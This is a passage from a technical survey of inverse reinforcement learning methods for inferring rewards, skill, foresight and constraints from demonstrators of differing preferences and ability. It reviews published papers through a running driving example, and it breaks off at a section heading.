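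Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, developed two versions of the hierarchical model. In the first, each demonstrator has their own reward and β, both drawn from a prior, and the noisy-choice model then determines their policy. The rewards of all states add up to 1, so that a larger reward can't have the same effect as a larger β. The simplest way to fit this model is to draw many possible populations, draw a reward and a β for every demonstrator from each, and weight each complete draw by how probable it makes all the recordings. This is inefficient because few draws suit every demonstrator at once, so Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf also tried a random walk like PolicyWalk's.

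The second version drops the noisy-choice model, which Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf consider awkward and hard to justify. It first infers which policies could have produced the recordings, without considering any reward. The prior is on ε, the most value a policy could lose compared with the best one, and small losses are more plausible than large ones. For a given ε, all rewards under which the policy loses less than ε are equally plausible.

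This prior may be easier to state, but it has a drawback on the ten-stretch road. A driver who goes fast with probability 0.9 loses less than 0.5 units over the whole road for any w between about 0.65 and 0.83. Since the prior favours small losses, the most plausible weight is 0.67, the tie point, as it was with GIRL.

In one experiment, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf divided ten demonstrations among one, two, five or ten tasks with different rewards. The first version's advantage over a program that copied the demonstrators grew with the number of tasks. With longer demonstrations of a single task, the second version consistently outperformed copying, while the first version converged slowly when fitted by simple sampling.

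They also compared the first version with a flat model that assumes one reward for everyone, in randomly generated environments with one 50-step demonstration per task. With 20 tasks, the flat model's agents outperformed the noisy demonstrators, and the hierarchical model's agents did better still. Adding tasks helped the hierarchical model and slowly made the flat one worse. However, the simulated rewards came from the kind of population the hierarchical model assumes, and the demonstrators followed the noisy-choice model, so the experiment measures the gain from sharing only when those assumptions hold.

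### Learning about roads a driver has never used

Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, share information in a different way. They describe everyone's choices as mixtures of a few common patterns. If a₀ is a reference action, such as staying in lane, driver i's choices follow

log [P(a | s) / P(a₀ | s)] = Wᵢ₁φ₁(s,a) + … + Wᵢₖφₖ(s,a)

The functions φ are the patterns, which the program learns from all the drivers together instead of taking them as given. Each driver has only k personal numbers, called loadings. The program then converts each pattern into a reward and combines these rewards using the same loadings. A new driver adds k numbers to estimate, but no new reward calculation. In their tests, computing time grew roughly as the number of agents to the power 0.21, and with 128 agents the method was up to 13 times as fast as fitting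 each one separately. (The shortcut behind this speed skips a correction to the rewards, which made little or no difference in a direct comparison.)

Sharing patterns helps when each driver visits only a few places. Suppose the slow driver has never taken a mountain road. The program can estimate the driver's loadings from their choices on other roads, estimate the mountain road's patterns from other people's choices there, and combine the two. But this works only if the people who use the mountain road weigh time and risk differently from one another. If they all have w = 0.81, their choices reveal only one combination of the road's time and risk, which isn't enough to predict what someone with w = 0.52 would do.

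The method also requires choices to fit a small number of patterns, and Tran and colleagues point out that weighted-sum rewards don't guarantee this. The requirement is met exactly on the ten-stretch road, where the log-odds of going fast are a linear function of w. When earlier choices affect later ones, the best way to drive can change abruptly with the weights, and more patterns may be needed. The method would represent a driver with an unusual motive, such as disliking lorries, as a mixture of other people's motives. Tran and colleagues' tests included a simulated recommendation system but no driving.

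*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) applies a similar idea to people's ratings of short clips of robot behaviour. Each user supplies only a few noisy labels, so a reward fitted to one user alone is highly unstable. The method first trains a shared network on everyone's trajectories to predict how the state will change next. It then freezes this network and fits only the final stage to the labels, separately for each group of users.

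### A common task and a personal strategy

Drivers with different styles may still agree on the main goal. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, split each reward accordingly:

reward of strategy i = task reward + αᵢ × strategy reward i

All the strategies share the task reward. MSRD represents this shared reward and each strategy's own reward with neural networks, which it trains with AIRL, the adversarial method that CoMI-IRL can also use. MSRD requires each demonstration to be labeled with the strategy it follows.

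The demonstrations alone can't determine how to split the reward between task and strategy, because adding a term to the task reward and subtracting it from every strategy reward leaves the totals unchanged. MSRD resolves this by penalising large strategy rewards, which moves what the strategies share into the task reward. The task reward therefore depends on which drivers are in the data. With three fast drivers and one slow one, the smallest total adjustment gives a common weight of 0.81 and leaves the slow driver as the only one with a personal style. With three slow drivers and one fast one, the common weight would be 0.52.

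Chen and colleagues tested MSRD on a simulated pendulum with 20 strategies, such as leaning left or right, and on a one-legged robot that either hopped or crawled. The table gives the correlation between learned and true rewards. For the strategy rewards, they trained AIRL on each strategy separately.

| Reward | MSRD | AIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, task | 0.998 | 0.51 |
| Pendulum, strategies (average) | 0.779 | 0.635 |
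| Robot, task | 0.943 | 0.89 |
| Robot, hopping | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Robot, crawling | 0.93 | 0.82 |

The largest gain is in the pendulum's task reward, where AIRL failed to separate the task from the particular strategies in its demonstrations. But the researchers created the demonstrators by combining the task reward with a reward for being different, so the true rewards had exactly the form that MSRD assumes.

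Ten students also guided a robot arm through three table-tennis strokes. After 30 minutes of training on each stroke, the robot hit 83% of the balls. It did best with topspin, returning 90%. Nobody knows the students' true rewards, so this test can't show whether the split was correct. The students were also told to perform each stroke, so the strategies were not personal preferences.

Some of the same researchers later found that MSRD's agents could perform badly. Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, gave three methods ten demonstrations of each of three tasks and measured how much true task reward their agents earned:

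| Task | AIRL | MSRD | FLAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | −173 | −166 | −39 |
| Landing a spacecraft | −7,418 | −9,895 | −6,347 |
| Walking on two legs | −30,637 | −74,166 | −7,064 |

MSRD did worse than plain AIRL on two of the three tasks. FLAIR, the new method, keeps the split into task and strategy but doesn't need labels. When a new demonstration arrives, FLAIR first tries to reproduce it by averaging the actions of existing policies, and trains a new strategy only if no average comes close enough. Averaging needed 78% fewer episodes than training a new policy, and in a run of 100 demonstrations FLAIR created only about eleven strategies. Averaging could save a lot of data if a new driver's style lies between two known ones. It could also be dangerous in traffic, because averaging a swerve to the left and a swerve to the right would send the car straight ahead.

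### Common rules and personal weights

Drivers also share rules and physical barriers. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOCI, which infers one set of forbidden states for everyone and separate reward weights for each group of demonstrators. It uses the maximum-entropy model but gives any trip through a forbidden state a probability of zero. MOCI uses EM to sort the trips into groups and fit the weights. Then, from the states that no demonstrator visited, it forbids the one that most increases the probability of the recordings. It repeats this until the improvement falls below a chosen threshold.

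The threshold matters because forbidding an unvisited state can never make the recorded trips less probable. It only removes trips that nobody took, which leaves more probability for the recorded ones. If the threshold is too low, the program forbids states that the demonstrators merely disliked or had no reason to visit.

Shah and colleagues tested MOCI on small grids with ten trips by a demonstrator who liked grass and ten by one who liked rocks. Neither could enter water. MOCI correctly identified the water as forbidden, but it also mislabeled some ordinary squares that neither demonstrator had visited. On a 5-by-5 grid, its mean squared error in identifying forbidden squares was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two methods that assume a single kind of demonstrator.

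Separating the two preferences seems to contribute little to this improvement. In a further test with 50 sets of demonstrations, MOCI had an average error of 0.023 with two groups and 0.027 with only one, a small difference compared with the variation between sets. Using two groups instead of one made each trip only about 3% more probable. With two groups, about 13% of the squares that MOCI marked as forbidden were actually open.

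On a road, MOCI could infer that driving on the hard shoulder is forbidden just because no demonstrator did it. If a single driver crossed a solid line, MOCI would rule out that line as a constraint for everyone. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that MOCI cannot infer rules that people sometimes break, such as speed limits, and that it needs to be given the number of groups in advance.

### A continuous range of drivers

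*Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2020) learns a distribution of cost functions (negative rewards) over drivers. It compares two versions of the method. The first clusters trips by their features and uses CIOC to fit a cost function to each cluster. The second fits a cost function to each trip. For a new driver, it averages the cost-function weights of the k recorded trips with the most similar features, giving more influence to the trips that are most similar.

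The second version might help with a driver who goes fast on seven of the ten stretches. If the only types are w = 0.81 and w = 0.52, this driver almost certainly belongs to the faster type, which goes fast on nine. Averaging the weights of drivers who went fast nine and five times gives 0.74, close to the 0.72 estimated for this driver alone.

The researchers first simulated 2,000 trips with varied cost functions, then used 270 recorded trips through German and American roundabouts, 210 for training and 60 for testing. They chose trips with little interaction between cars and used acceleration, jerk and deviation from a desired speed as features. The table gives the average distance between predicted and actual positions.

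| Method | Simulated trips | Roundabout trips |
|---|---|---|
| One cost function | 0.056 m | 9.91 m |
| Clusters | 0.0098 m | 8.67 m |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.0032 m | 6.46 m |

On real trips, the clusters reduced the error by 13% and the nearest neighbours by 35%. The errors are much larger than in the earlier roundabout comparison, probably because there the model's alternatives shared the recorded trip's start and goal. The best number of neighbours was 1 in the simulation but 19 on real trips, because a cost function fitted to one short, noisy recording is unreliable. Sun and colleagues report the 6.46 m error for 19 neighbours because it was the lowest, so it is somewhat optimistic if they used the test trips to choose 19.

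They also ran two user studies with the same ten students, all familiar with autonomous driving. In the first, each student watched 60 videos of trips generated from the clusters' cost functions and said whether the driver was holding a desired speed, minimising acceleration or showing no preference. The answers matched the clusters well. This suggests that the cost functions produce recognisably different driving, but the study didn't test whether real drivers fall into these types. In the second, the students saw a recorded trip beside two simulations of it and picked the better imitation. Their choices favoured both new versions over the single cost function.

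Both versions assume that trips with similar features have similar costs, which fails when heavy traffic makes hurried and relaxed drivers behave alike.

### Preferences that change during a drive

The order of a driver's choices can show a change in preferences that the totals don't. Suppose one driver goes fast on the first five stretches and slow on the last five, while another alternates between fast and slow. Both take 15 minutes and run 20 units of risk, so a model with a fixed reward gives both the same weight, w = 0.67. A second model lets the weight switch between 0.81 and 0.52, with a 10% chance of switching between one stretch and the next. Compared with the fixed weight, this model makes the first driver's record about ten times as probable and the second driver's about 60 times less probable.

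Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions*, model drivers whose preferences can change during a trip. For example, a driver plans to take a motorway to lunch but changes route when a toll comes into effect. At each step, the driver acts on one of several hidden reward functions and may then switch to another, with a probability that depends on the state or on measurements such as the car's speed. EM estimates the rewards and switching probabilities together, and a standard algorithm then finds the most probable division of each trip into segments.

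In one simulation, the demonstrator sometimes turned back at a barrier. The researchers removed every trip that passed a particular barrier, and the program still predicted the switching there accurately because it had learned how barriers affect switching in general. If it had estimated a separate probability for each place, it would have had no data for that barrier.

They then applied the method to 59 taxi trips in Singapore with the same origin and destination, on a network of 193 road segments. It found two reward functions:

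| Feature | Weight when driving directly | Weight when detouring |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from destination | −49.0 | −9.2 |
| Jalan Bukit Merah (on the shortest route) | 35.7 | 23.7 |
| Depot Road | 16.3 | 30.5 |

Drivers heading directly for the destination rarely changed their intention. Those on a detour tended to continue it at low speed and switch to driving directly at high speed. EM without switching between intentions found two versions of driving directly and missed the detours.

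The switching model also gave the recorded trips a higher probability, but this is weak evidence because the score included the trips used for training, and the simpler model is a special case of the switching one. It is also unclear what the switches mean. In the trip that Nguyen and colleagues discuss, the taxi was slow because it was climbing a slip road and sped up after leaving it, so the apparent effect of speed could be an effect of location. The model also assumes that all the taxi drivers share two rewards and a switching rule, so lasting differences between drivers can appear as changes of mind.

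In Nguyen and colleagues' model, the next switch depends on the current reward and situation, not on how long the driver has been stuck in traffic. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) introduce PRISM in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*. It uses a recurrent neural network to summarise the trip so far. At each step, the network assigns every intention a weight, which replaces a group's share in EM. PRISM then sorts single actions and refits the rewards, as EM does with whole trips.

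The first test used a grid where a simulated demonstrator became more likely to give up with each barrier it met. PRISM predicted the demonstrator's choices best, but recovering the rewards was harder. The table gives the error in the value of the recovered behaviour (lower is better).

| Method | Heading for the goal | Giving up |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 2.40 | 5.60 |
| HIQL (switching without memory) | 2.51 | 6.12 |
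| IAVI (one reward) | 2.06 | 6.74 |

The single reward was the most accurate for heading to the goal, even though the demonstrator had two rewards. PRISM was better only at describing what happened after the demonstrator gave up.

On recordings of ten thirsty mice in a maze, PRISM separated the intentions of seeking water, returning home and exploring. It gave the mice's choices in unseen recordings a typical probability of 52% (average log-probability −0.65), compared with 48% (−0.73) for SWIRL, which uses a fixed window of past steps. Part of this gain may come from hindsight, because PRISM's network receives the action taken at a step when it assigns that step's intention. This is reasonable for analysing a finished recording, but when a car predicts another driver's next move, that move hasn't happened yet. PRISM also requires a limited set of discrete states, and Sheng and colleagues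 (2026) did not test it on driving.

Adding intentions kept improving the score, which rose from −1.81 with two to −0.82 with six on recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. With four intentions, the segments resembled approaching, grasping, carrying and idling, but with five or more they became too short to interpret. If the reward can change at every step, it can explain any driving perfectly. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) limits these changes by looking for the explanation with the fewest switches, or by requiring the rewards at different times to share a few features.

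A model's assumed chance of switching also affects whether it treats an unusual choice as a mistake or a change of preference. Suppose the fast driver makes one slow choice halfway along the road. If the chance of switching between w = 0.81 and w = 0.52 is 10% per stretch, that choice is about seven times as likely to be a mistake as a change of preference. If the chance is 50%, a change of preference is nine times as likely as a mistake.

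## Is a demonstrator unskilled, or after something else?

The fast driver's nine fast choices in ten gave w = 0.81 only because the calculation assumed β = 5. If β is unknown, the same record fits very different drivers. It fits a careless driver with w = 1 and β = 2.2, who wants only to save time but sometimes fails to act on it. It also fits a careful driver with w = 0.74 and β = 10, who only slightly prefers going fast. A slow choice gives the careless driver 1 unit less reward than a fast one, but gives the careful driver only 0.22 less. The record determines only the product β(3w − 2), which must equal ln 9, or about 2.20. More stretches of the same kind would measure this product more precisely but would not separate β from w.

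A different kind of stretch can separate them. Suppose some stretches are safer, so that going fast carries a risk of 2 instead of 3 and everything else stays the same. The advantage of going fast there is 2w − 1 instead of 3w − 2. Three drivers who behave identically on the original stretches now behave differently:

| β | w | Fast choices, original stretches | Fast choices, safer stretches |
|---|---|---|---|
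| 2.2 | 1.00 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 0.81 | 90% | 96% |
| 10 | 0.74 | 90% | 99% |

This works because β multiplies both advantages by the same factor, while w changes their ratio. A driver with w = 0.8 and β = 5, for example, goes fast with probability 0.88 on the original stretches and 0.95 on the safer ones. The log-odds are 2 and 3, which gives two equations:

β(3w − 2) = 2

β(2w − 1) = 3

Subtracting twice the upper equation from three times the lower one gives β = 5 and then w = 0.8, the only pair of values that fits both equations.

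In practice, this takes a lot of data. With ten stretches of each kind, the standard error of β is about 4.9, nearly as large as β itself. Reducing it to 1 takes about 240 of each. In 62% of records this short, the driver would go fast on all ten safer stretches. If the driver also went fast on nine of the ten original stretches, the best fit would be a w barely above 2/3 and a β that grows without limit.

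The calculation also assumes that β is the same on both kinds of stretch, that mistakes follow the noisy-choice model, and that the driver dislikes both delay and risk. The driver's choices alone can't confirm all of these assumptions.

### Why simplicity does not settle the question

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function plus a planner. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's biases and mistakes.

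Even if an observer knows what a person would do in every situation, any reward function fits that behaviour, because some planner turns that reward function into the person's policy. The most trivial such planner ignores the reward and always produces that policy. Further recordings can't help, since the observer can already predict them. Whatever an agent does on this person's behalf, its regret is at least half of the largest possible under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

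Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and they find that three useless explanations are among the simplest:

- The person wants nothing and follows the policy by rote.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for each action they actually take and 0 for any other, and always picks the highest immediate reward.
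- The person gets −1 for each action they actually take and 0 for any other, and always picks the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these needs only the policy and a few more lines of code. No explanation can be much shorter than the policy, because applying its planner to its reward function reproduces the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic explanation has to be longer. They don't prove this, but they argue that such an explanation has to specify the person's biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner has to include such facts.

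We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a reward function from its exact opposite. On the ten-stretch road, the driver with w = 0.8 and β = 5 makes the same choices as someone who enjoys delay and risk in the same proportions but has a β of −5, and so tends to pick the option they like less. The safer stretches don't help, because reversing the signs of both β and the reward leaves their product unchanged on every stretch.

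The argument has a technical gap because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the realistic explanation is the shortest. The result therefore covers only "reasonable" languages, a term with no agreed definition. A more practical limitation is that the result doesn't show how much an observer has to assume. On the ten-stretch road, requiring β to be positive is enough to rule out the driver who loves risk. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge each other's mistakes and often agree, and conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions that don't come from observation.

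### Adding assumptions or known rewards

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a program could learn the planner from data. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar situations. This alone doesn't rule out the opposite reward function, so they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows the person's reward function in some situations.

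Their planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. When the rewards are known for 7,000 maps, the program trains the network on those maps. It then keeps the network fixed and adjusts the estimated rewards on 1,000 other maps until the network reproduces the observed policies. When no rewards are known, the program first trains the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the network and the estimated rewards together.

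The test used grids of 14 by 14 squares and twelve types of simulated demonstrator. Six made no random errors: an optimal one, two that overvalued immediate rewards, a short-sighted one, one that was overconfident that its moves would succeed, and one that was underconfident. The other six were noisy versions of these. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an agent earned by planning for the inferred reward.

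| Demonstrator | Program assumes an optimal demonstrator | Program assumes noisy choices | Learned planner, some rewards known | Learned planner, demonstrator near optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 88.5% |
| Short-sighted | 82.8% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 82.6% |
| Noisy | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 91.3% |
| Noisy and overconfident | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |

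Learning the planner worked better on average than either fixed assumption. When no rewards were known, assuming near-optimality was essential. Without the initial training on optimal agents, the average fell from 86.4% to 2.6%.

Shah and colleagues (2019) are nevertheless cautious, because the neural network plans only approximately. With an optimal demonstrator, a program that planned exactly earned 98.1%, and they conclude that approximate planning loses more than learning the biases gains. Their results are less discouraging when averaged over all twelve types of demonstrator, where the exact planner, which assumed an optimal demonstrator, earned only 71.9% because it did as badly as the network on several noisy types.

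Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, do not use a planner. They train a network on examples of behaviour with known rewards, so that it learns to predict the reward directly from the behaviour. On the grids of Shah and colleagues (2019), the network came close to the maximum for every type of demonstrator. It also worked in simulated robot tasks where the demonstrators consistently aimed at the wrong place, because the training examples showed how the wrong place related to the right one. In another test, the demonstrators reached towards the place where an object should go but never picked it up. An agent trained on the inferred reward closed 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for an agent trained on the true reward.

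These results took 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. In a test with demonstrations that circled the wrong spot, cutting this to 80 tasks and 100 labelled states reduced the agent's progress from 78% to 2%. The method also requires new demonstrators to behave like those in the training data. This is a problem for driving because nobody knows real drivers' true rewards. A driving game with a score would supply known rewards, but people may make different mistakes in a game than on a road.

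### Estimating weights and skill together

Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, estimate both the skill and the reward function of people who steer a robot by remote control, without any known rewards. They measure skill by a temperature that is higher for people who make more mistakes, so the β values given here are the reciprocals of their temperatures. They use a variant of the noisy-choice model in which an action is worth more if it leaves several good options open.

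They compare two ways of doing the calculation. The discrete method starts from a list of candidate weights, pairs each with six levels of skill between β = 0.1 and β = 100, and assigns every pair the same initial probability. It updates these probabilities after each trip and has to solve the planning problem only once for each pair. The other method samples weights and skill together in a random walk, much as PolicyWalk samples rewards. It isn't restricted to a list, but it has to solve the planning problem repeatedly.

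In the simulations, a robot crossed a map with preferred roads, areas to avoid, slow zones and busy zones. The reward depended on these four features and the length of the path. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues ran the discrete method on 300 cases: five maps, five runs on each, lists of 5, 10, 15 or 20 candidate weights, and low, medium or high skill. Each case had 20 trips. They compared the joint estimate with two conditions in which the program held a false belief:

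- **False weights.** The program assumed the wrong preferences and estimated only skill. Its estimates were worse than the joint ones, especially for people of medium and high skill. At low skill, both approaches recognised a beginner but couldn't tell β = 0.2 from β = 0.1. Doubling the number of trips to 40 helped the joint estimate and did nothing for the other.
- **False skill.** The program assumed the wrong level of skill and estimated only the weights. The regret was about 100 times higher than with joint estimation.

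The factor of 100 probably exaggerates the harm a wrong β usually does. The false value always came from a different skill group, like mistaking an expert for a beginner, and the joint method's list always contained the right answer. When the list lacked the right answer, regret was about six times higher and the error in estimated skill tripled.

The joint method usually identified the right skill group within five trips, and its regret was close to zero after about ten. Estimating the weights took about 15 trips. An agent can therefore choose good actions before the program has estimated the person's exact weights.

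Carreno-Medrano and colleagues compared the two methods on 100 new cases in which the true weights were not on the list. With 40 trips, the discrete method had about 2.5 times the regret of the sampling method and 1.5 times its error in skill. The two methods estimated the weights almost equally well, with a similarity to the true weights of 0.88 for the discrete method and 0.90 for sampling, where 1 is a perfect match. The discrete method was four times as fast, and sampling needed at least 20 trips to perform as well.

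They then applied the discrete method to real people. Each person marked preferred roads and restricted areas on the plan of a simulated warehouse, then steered a robot across the warehouse. Six people's recordings were usable. Each person had only one trip, so the program updated its probabilities after every action.

| User | Skill (β) | Weight on short path | Weight on avoiding restricted areas | Weight on preferred roads | Steps taken | Steps against a road's direction |
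|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 3.6 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0 | 148 | 3 |
| 02 | 3.3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 130 | 15 |
| 06 | 3.3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 162 | 23 |
| 07 | 1.1 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 132 | 15 |
| 05 | 1.0 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.34 | 168 | 36 |
| 08 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 | 176 | 40 |

Users 05 and 08 took the longest paths, but the program still gave them high weights on short paths and attributed the detours to a lack of skill. User 07 drove about as well as user 02 by these counts but received a β only a third as high. The posterior for user 07 had two peaks. One corresponded to a skilled person who didn't care about the preferred roads, and the other to an unskilled person who didn't care about restricted areas. A single trip was not enough data to tell which was right, and the averages in the table match neither peak.

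As a check, Carreno-Medrano and colleagues computed the best path under each person's inferred weights. All six were shorter than the person's own path, and four had fewer steps in the wrong direction. But planning for any reward that favours short paths tends to shorten the path, so this is weak evidence that the weights are right. Some of the weights also appear to be wrong. User 01 spent 86 of 148 steps on the preferred roads, but the best path under the inferred weights didn't use them at all. User 08 had personally marked the restricted areas and never entered one, but the inferred weight for avoiding them was zero.

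### Drivers who look only a few seconds ahead

Some mistakes are systematic, and no value of β describes them. Suppose that two of the three units of risk from going fast arise only on the next stretch, when the car catches up with slower traffic. A driver who thinks only about the present stretch sees a risk of 1 at either speed, so going fast seems to save a minute at no extra risk. Even the slow driver, with w = 0.52 and β = 5, would then go fast on 93% of stretches. A program that assumes full foresight would return w = 0.84 from those choices.

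A wrong assumption about the discount factor has a similar effect. Changes to a reward function that cancel out along a trip under one discount factor don't cancel out under any other. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a program with the wrong discount factor may therefore infer a reward whose best policy is wrong for the driver. This result holds for all the standard models of behaviour, as does a parallel result about wrong transition probabilities.

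Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, therefore estimate foresight along with the reward. Their data include 47 people playing a driving game on a three-lane road, where points rise with the square of speed and a collision ends the drive. They train four policies on one shared reward. The policies add up rewards over the next 2.4, 3.2, 4.0 and 4.8 seconds respectively, and use a learned estimate for later rewards. Another network then mixes the four policies according to the situation. The table shows how often each method's most probable action matched what people did in new episodes, including episodes from 52 people who played a game about crossing a road on foot.

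| Method | Driving | Crossing on foot |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, unlimited foresight | 62.9% | 54.9% |
| One limited horizon | 65.4% | 61.0% |
| Several horizons, mix fixed within an episode | 67.5% | 61.7% |
| Several horizons, mix varies with the situation | 71.8% | 64.7% |
| Behaviour cloning | 79.4% | 68.9% |

In the driving game, limiting foresight accounts for only 2.5 of the 8.9 percentage points gained. The rest comes from mixing several policies, and a flexible mixture might fit people better even if foresight played no role. The recovered reward also changed little. In driving, its correlation with the standard method's reward was 0.86, about the same as the correlation between two training runs of a single method.

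The mixture might still measure how far ahead a particular driver looks. When a car was close in front, the method gave more weight to longer horizons, especially for people who described themselves as impulsive. But the size of this shift for each person was only weakly consistent across training runs (0.17 to 0.28), so it is not yet a reliable measure of individual skill.

### Expecting the wrong thing from other drivers

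A driver who lets another car merge may care a lot about safety, or may just expect the other car to push in. To separate these explanations, *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (Tian, Tomizuka and Sun, 2021) estimates how deeply each driver reasons about the other. A level-0 driver treats other cars as stationary obstacles and maximises immediate reward. A level-1 driver expects others to behave like level-0 drivers, a level-2 driver expects level-1 behaviour, and so on. The method treats choices at each level as noisy, and estimates the levels and the reward weights together.

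A driver's expectations are right only if the other driver is exactly one level below, so a higher level is not always an advantage. The levels therefore describe what drivers expect of others more than how skilled the drivers are.

Tian and colleagues used 30 recordings of forced merges for training and 15 for testing. Their reward function weighted progress, comfort and safety. They compared their method with one that assigns every driver the same level and one that fixes in advance who leads and who follows.

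| Method | Average distance from actual trajectories | Correct predictions of who yields |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated levels | 10.9 | 93% |
| Same level for everyone | 17.4 | 73% |
| Leader and follower fixed in advance | 24.0 | 60% |

The recovered weights also depended on how the program treated the drivers' levels or roles. With estimated levels, the merging driver balanced safety, comfort and progress, while the driver who already had the lane cared mostly about progress and comfort. When the program put everyone at the same level, both drivers seemed to care mostly about safety and comfort. With fixed roles, the weights of the driver in the lane varied with where the fitting started, and some runs emphasised safety while others emphasised progress. Nobody knows the drivers' true weights, and there were only 15 test merges, but the better predictions give some reason to trust the weights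 from estimated levels.

### Caring about a feature without attending to it

A driver may be reliable about some things and careless about others. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, represent this by giving each feature its own β. The probability of a trip is then proportional to

exp(β₁w₁f₁ + β₂w₂f₂ + … + βₖwₖfₖ)

where f₁ is the trip's total of the first feature. Each weight appears only multiplied by its own β, so demonstrations can't separate the two. On the ten-stretch road, the driver with w = 0.8 and β = 5 has products of 4 for time and 1 for risk. Someone who weighs time and risk equally, but has a β of 8 for time and 2 for risk, has the same products and makes the same choices on every possible stretch. Adding safer stretches no longer helps.

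Merker and colleagues deal with this by having the robot ask for more demonstrations. A language model first removes features irrelevant to the task. People usually keep a feature steady if they are attending to it, so the robot looks for remaining features that vary a lot between demonstrations. It then names the feature it is unsure about, for example the distance to a laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that take this feature into account. When it fits the weights, it assumes a high β for that feature in the new demonstrations and a low β in the old ones.

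In simulations of a robot arm carrying a coffee cup, this recovered the reward with fewer extra demonstrations than asking about random features. In a study with a real arm, 12 people gave new demonstrations under three conditions. The robot asked for them without guidance, first showed what it had learned, or named the neglected feature. The learned reward improved only when the robot named the feature, by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. It got worse by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 when the robot first showed what it had learned.

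The improvement depended on the assumed values of β. If the program treated all demonstrations alike, the reward also got worse, by 0.017, when the robot had named the feature. If it used the special values in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. Naming the feature seems to help mainly because the program can then take into account what the person was attending to. Participants didn't find the task significantly easier when the robot named the feature, and only five of the 12 preferred having it named.

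The study can't show that the method distinguishes inattention from indifference. The researchers told all participants to care about all four features, so none was supposed to be indifferent, and the robot always named the feature that really was neglected.

### When the model of mistakes is wrong

A program can fit the choices perfectly and still get the weights badly wrong. Suppose a driver with w = 0.7 is distracted on one stretch in five and picks a speed at random there, but takes the better option on all the others. This driver goes fast on 90% of the original stretches and 90% of the safer ones. The noisy-choice model reproduces both figures exactly with w = 1 and β = 2.2, which describes someone who doesn't care about risk at all. More data from these stretches would not correct the error.

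On other roads, an agent with w = 1 goes fast no matter how dangerous it is, while the driver slows down once going fast adds more than 2.3 units of risk. The error would show on stretches where going fast adds three units of risk, because the driver would go fast on 10% of them and the model predicts 90%.

According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a program that assumes an optimal demonstrator tolerates no departure from that assumption, while the noisy-choice model tolerates many and maximum entropy falls somewhere in between. Schwarzer and colleagues explain that the noisy-choice model gives the correct optimal policies only if people choose the best action more often than any other. The distracted driver meets this condition, and an agent with w = 1 does choose correctly on both kinds of recorded stretch.

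Correct weights are much harder to guarantee. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that very mild errors in the model of behaviour can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. Schwarzer and colleagues also cite a 2023 result by Hong and others that, for continuous actions such as steering, an arbitrarily small error in the model can make the weights almost arbitrarily wrong. These are worst cases, and many errors do less damage. In the grids of Shah and colleagues (2019), treating a short-sighted demonstrator as optimal still earned 83% of the maximum reward, close to the 87% earned when the demonstrator really was optimal.

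If an observer knows what kind of mistake a person makes, the observer can learn more from the mistake than from perfect behaviour. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give an example with two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the observer can't tell which one they prefer. An over-optimistic person risks the hole to head for the larger reward, which shows their preference.

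## What can be learned from people of unequal skill doing the same task?

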